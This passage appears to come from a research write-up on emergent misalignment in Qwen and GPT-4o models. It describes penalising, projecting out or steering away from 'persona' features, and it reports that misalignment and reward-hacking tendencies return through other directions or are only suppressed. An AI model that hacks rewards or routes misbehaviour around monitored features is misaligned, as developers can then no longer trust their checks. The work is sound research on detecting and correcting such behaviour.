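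The set of 20 penalised latents might also have been incomplete, and training could have found other directions in layer 20 that have the same effect. Alternatively, layers 21 to 32 could have learned to produce misaligned answers from layer 20 activations that looked harmless, since the penalty doesn't directly constrain those later layers.

To test the last explanation, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require changes in these later layers, though such changes could still contribute when the layers aren't frozen.

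Another test indicated that whatever caused the misaligned answers was already present at layer 20. As the misaligned model wrote each token, the researchers replaced its activation at that layer with the one the original model produced for the same text. This eliminated the misalignment without making answers incoherent, even though the later layers kept the misaligned model's weights.

The researchers then searched the misaligned model for latents again and found new ones in the same layer that could steer its behaviour. When they penalised the old and new latents together in another long run, misalignment stayed lower throughout. This supports the view that the original set was incomplete. Some of the misalignment that returned could also have come through the original latents, since a penalty discourages a rise in their activation but doesn't prevent it.

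Anthropic's researchers ran into a similar problem with persona vectors. According to Nadaf, when they penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

A retrained model can have low readings on a fixed list of features and still show the behaviour those features once drove. But misalignment returned in these experiments because the model kept training on bad advice. Training on honest solutions does not push a model to develop the same behaviour through other features. The risk is greater if corrective fine-tuning still rewards some hacks, or if the model later has another round of reinforcement learning with a flawed grader.

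### Projecting out the persona

Nadaf used a stricter method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Instead of penalising a persona feature, a projection deletes it from the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the persona subspace. With a single direction, the operation subtracts the activation's component along that direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the hacking model's activation was (3, 2) and its projection onto the persona vector (3, 4) was 3.4. Removing that component leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose projection is zero.

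Nadaf applied this projection at three middle layers while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, removing at most four of 5,120 directions at each layer. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model, so the test measured what the weights had learned without the persona.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%. Projecting out the persona subspace lowered the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data, whereas in BLOCK-EM it did. The training loss can outweigh a penalty like BLOCK-EM's but not a projection, which may explain the difference, though the two projects also used different models and blocked different numbers of layers.

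The random subspace is an imperfect control because directions that a model uses heavily carry more of its activation than random ones. Deleting them may therefore do more damage regardless of what they represent. The persona subspace also overlapped with a direction for the default assistant. Nadaf removed that overlap and repeated the experiment, and misalignment again stayed at 0.0%.

The projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour taught by the training data, with the share of financial answers that were reckless falling from 90.2% to 0.0%. Nadaf had decided in advance that this share should fall by no more than 5 percentage points, and counts the result as a failure. Part of the problem is the measure. The same alignment score determined both results, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned must also make the financial answers less reckless.

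Giving reckless advice may be part of the persona, in which case a model couldn't have one without the other. Or the projection may have left the model unable to portray any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, got a different result with insecure code. They projected out a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA. Of the model's coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, which made up 8.0% of its coherent code, compared with 10.4% in the random control. This was one training run, and the misalignment rates were low to begin with. The result suggests that bad coding habits depend less on the persona than reckless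 advice does, which may also apply to reward hacking in code.

### Bad code without the persona

Even when nothing blocks the persona, a model can learn to write insecure code with little broader misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code instead of using LoRA. At the end of training, about 11% of the model's code was insecure, but only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for the LoRA model. Its activations had moved slightly away from the persona direction, while the LoRA model's had moved towards it.

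Training on secure code also moved the fully trained models away from the persona, so the shift can't be used to tell whether their code was safe. But it shows that a persona feature can fall below its original level while a model learns a bad coding habit, so a developer who measured only that feature would have no reason to suspect the habit.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the models were using the persona to fit the insecure code. Pushing the original model towards the persona direction tended to improve its predictions of that code, and pushing it away made them worse. After full training, pushing either way made almost no difference.

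The researchers think that training uses the existing persona as a shortcut when it can change the model only a little, but builds a separate solution for the narrow task when it can change more. LoRA runs of different sizes fit this explanation. As the researchers made the adapter larger, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while insecure code became more common overall.

The account doesn't yet predict what will happen in a new model. Full training on bad medical advice made Qwen2.5-32B misaligned about 22% of the time, and full training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some bad data lies closer to the persona than other data, and that this distance varies between models, but their direct measure of it was weak.

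A developer could run the same prediction test on the hacking model, using hacks the model has already produced. If steering the model along a persona feature's direction hardly changes the probability it assigns to those hacks, they probably don't depend on that feature.

### Removing the persona after training

Blocking a feature during training shows whether the model needs that feature to learn a behaviour. By the time a developer has a retrained model, the model has already learned the behaviour. The persona could have helped it learn to hack but have little to do with how it hacks now.

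Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of an already misaligned model while it wrote its answers. This removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), even though the same subspace had been essential while the misalignment formed. Projecting out a random subspace removed none.

Some misalignment also remained in two related experiments. Drake and Eberstadt removed a model's persona direction from a band of layers after full training on bad medical advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) intervened on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. In each of three misaligned models, they picked the five heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction and replaced their output with the original model's. They tested each condition on only 144 answers to nine questions.

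| Model and bad data | What the researchers removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, financial advice | Persona subspace at three layers | 27.7% | about 18% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Persona direction in a band of layers | 21.4% | 9.8% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medical advice | Changes in five attention heads | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
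| Qwen2.5-3B, financial advice | Changes in five attention heads | 50.7% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extreme-sports advice | Changes in five attention heads | 41.7% | 11.1% | 73% |

The "about 18%" figure is Nadaf's 36% applied to the starting rate. In every row, blocking or removing random directions or heads had a much smaller effect or none, so the chosen components contribute to misalignment. However, between a quarter and two-thirds of the misaligned answers remained after those components were blocked or removed.

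Some of the misalignment probably remained because the researchers removed so little. When Drake and Eberstadt deleted the persona direction at every layer, misalignment fell to 3.1%, but the answers also became less coherent. They also deleted a persona direction from a model trained on insecure code, but this did not reduce misalignment in the medical model. A direction found in one kind of misaligned model may therefore be the wrong one to remove or monitor in a reward-hacking model.

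Steering can suppress a behaviour more than deleting a feature does. OpenAI reduced misalignment to below 1% by restoring the assistant persona latent. But steering can also suppress a behaviour that has some other cause, so it is weaker evidence than deletion that the behaviour depended on the feature.

### Suppression or removal

Nadaf proposes measuring how hard one has to push a corrected model before the behaviour comes back, to tell whether the correction removed the disposition or only suppressed it. If the correction removed the disposition, producing the behaviour should take a stronger push than it did before the correction.

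Nadaf tried this on a model after editing its weights. The edit removed the persona directions from the matrices that write into the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the edited model's activations in increasing doses, where a dose of 0.15 is a push 15% as long as a typical activation at that layer. At each dose, Nadaf compared the probabilities that the model gave to a misaligned answer $a^+$ and an aligned answer $a^-$ to the same question $q$:

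$$M = \log p(a^+ \mid q) - \log p(a^- \mid q)$$

A rise in $M$ means the model has shifted towards the misaligned answer, even if it would seldom write that answer. $M$ is therefore more sensitive than a count of bad answers, but it is a less direct measure of behaviour.

Misalignment reappeared at a dose of 0.15, the same dose as without the edit, and then grew slightly faster as the dose increased. When Nadaf extracted the persona again, this time from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the subspace that the edit should have cleared, so the edit had removed very little. In one further test, a prompt containing a trigger also restored the preference for misaligned answers.

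This is strong evidence against that particular edit but much weaker evidence about corrective fine-tuning. Nadaf's edits acted along directions that barely overlap with the weight changes that cause misalignment. In a related attempt, Nadaf subtracted a persona component that made up only 0.3% of the total change. Training on honest examples can alter any of the weights, so it might succeed where these edits failed.

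A developer would also need another comparison before relying on this test, because a model that becomes misaligned when the persona direction is added may have no misaligned disposition of its own. Adding the direction at a dose of 0.30 made even the original Qwen model misaligned in 45.4% of its answers, although it had never trained on bad data.

The dose at which the retrained model starts to hack is useful when compared with the dose the original model needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model starts to hack at a dose of 0.20 and the hacking model at 0.03. If the retrained model starts at 0.20, it has become as resistant as the original. If it starts at 0.08, some of the disposition probably remains, even if the model never hacks at a dose of zero.

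Nadaf, an independent researcher working alone, ran all these experiments on one Qwen model using LoRA, and none involved reward hacking. The mechanism may be absent from other models, since Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

### When steering away makes things worse

Drake and Eberstadt tried to keep a persona out of a model by steering away from it during training, and the misalignment rate roughly doubled. They trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from 24.0% to 51.2% in one run, and from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Steering along random directions gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona. Nadaf describes the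 result as coming from a single run, but the original paper reports all three.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose a model fits the bad advice best when its projection onto the persona direction is 3. If the researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the weights have to produce 5. Once the steering stops, the projection rises to 5, and the model has a stronger persona than ordinary training would have given it.

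The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic's preventative steering adds the persona vector during training instead of subtracting it. With the vector added, the weights need to produce less of it to fit the training data. A projection removes all of the vector, however much the weights produce, so producing more doesn't reduce the training loss. The example is simpler than the real model, in which the effect of the bad advice was spread over many components of the weight change.

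Steering a model away from a persona while its training data still contains hacks could badly mislead a developer. The persona feature might look normal while the steering is on, and its higher level would appear only after the developer turned the steering off for release. Honest training examples shouldn't create the same pressure to compensate, since they don't reward the persona.

### What to repeat on hacking models

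Researchers could test whether hacking depends on a persona by training three copies of one original model on the same hackable coding tasks. During training, they would project out the persona subspace in the first copy and a random subspace that carries a similar share of the activations in the second. The third copy would train without any projection.

If all three learn to hack equally fast, the persona isn't needed for learning to hack. If the first copy never learns to hack, the researchers should check that it can still solve ordinary problems and edit a test file when a user asks. If it can't, the projection may have removed an ability instead of a disposition. Hidden tests would let them count hacks directly instead of judging hacking on the same scale as general alignment, the way Nadaf judged reckless advice.

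Researchers should also set the persona features to zero in a model that has already been trained to hack, and count how many hacks remain. If the number fell by a third, as it did in Nadaf's model, that would mean most of the hacking could continue without those features.

In the closest equivalent of the long BLOCK-EM runs, researchers would put the retrained model back on hackable tasks while holding its persona features at their original level, and would train a copy of the original model under the same restriction. Both would need to train well past the point where the restriction first seems to work, because the BLOCK-EM penalty looked successful after one pass and had largely failed after two. If the retrained model returned to hacking much sooner than the original learned to hack, something other than those features must have preserved what it had learned.
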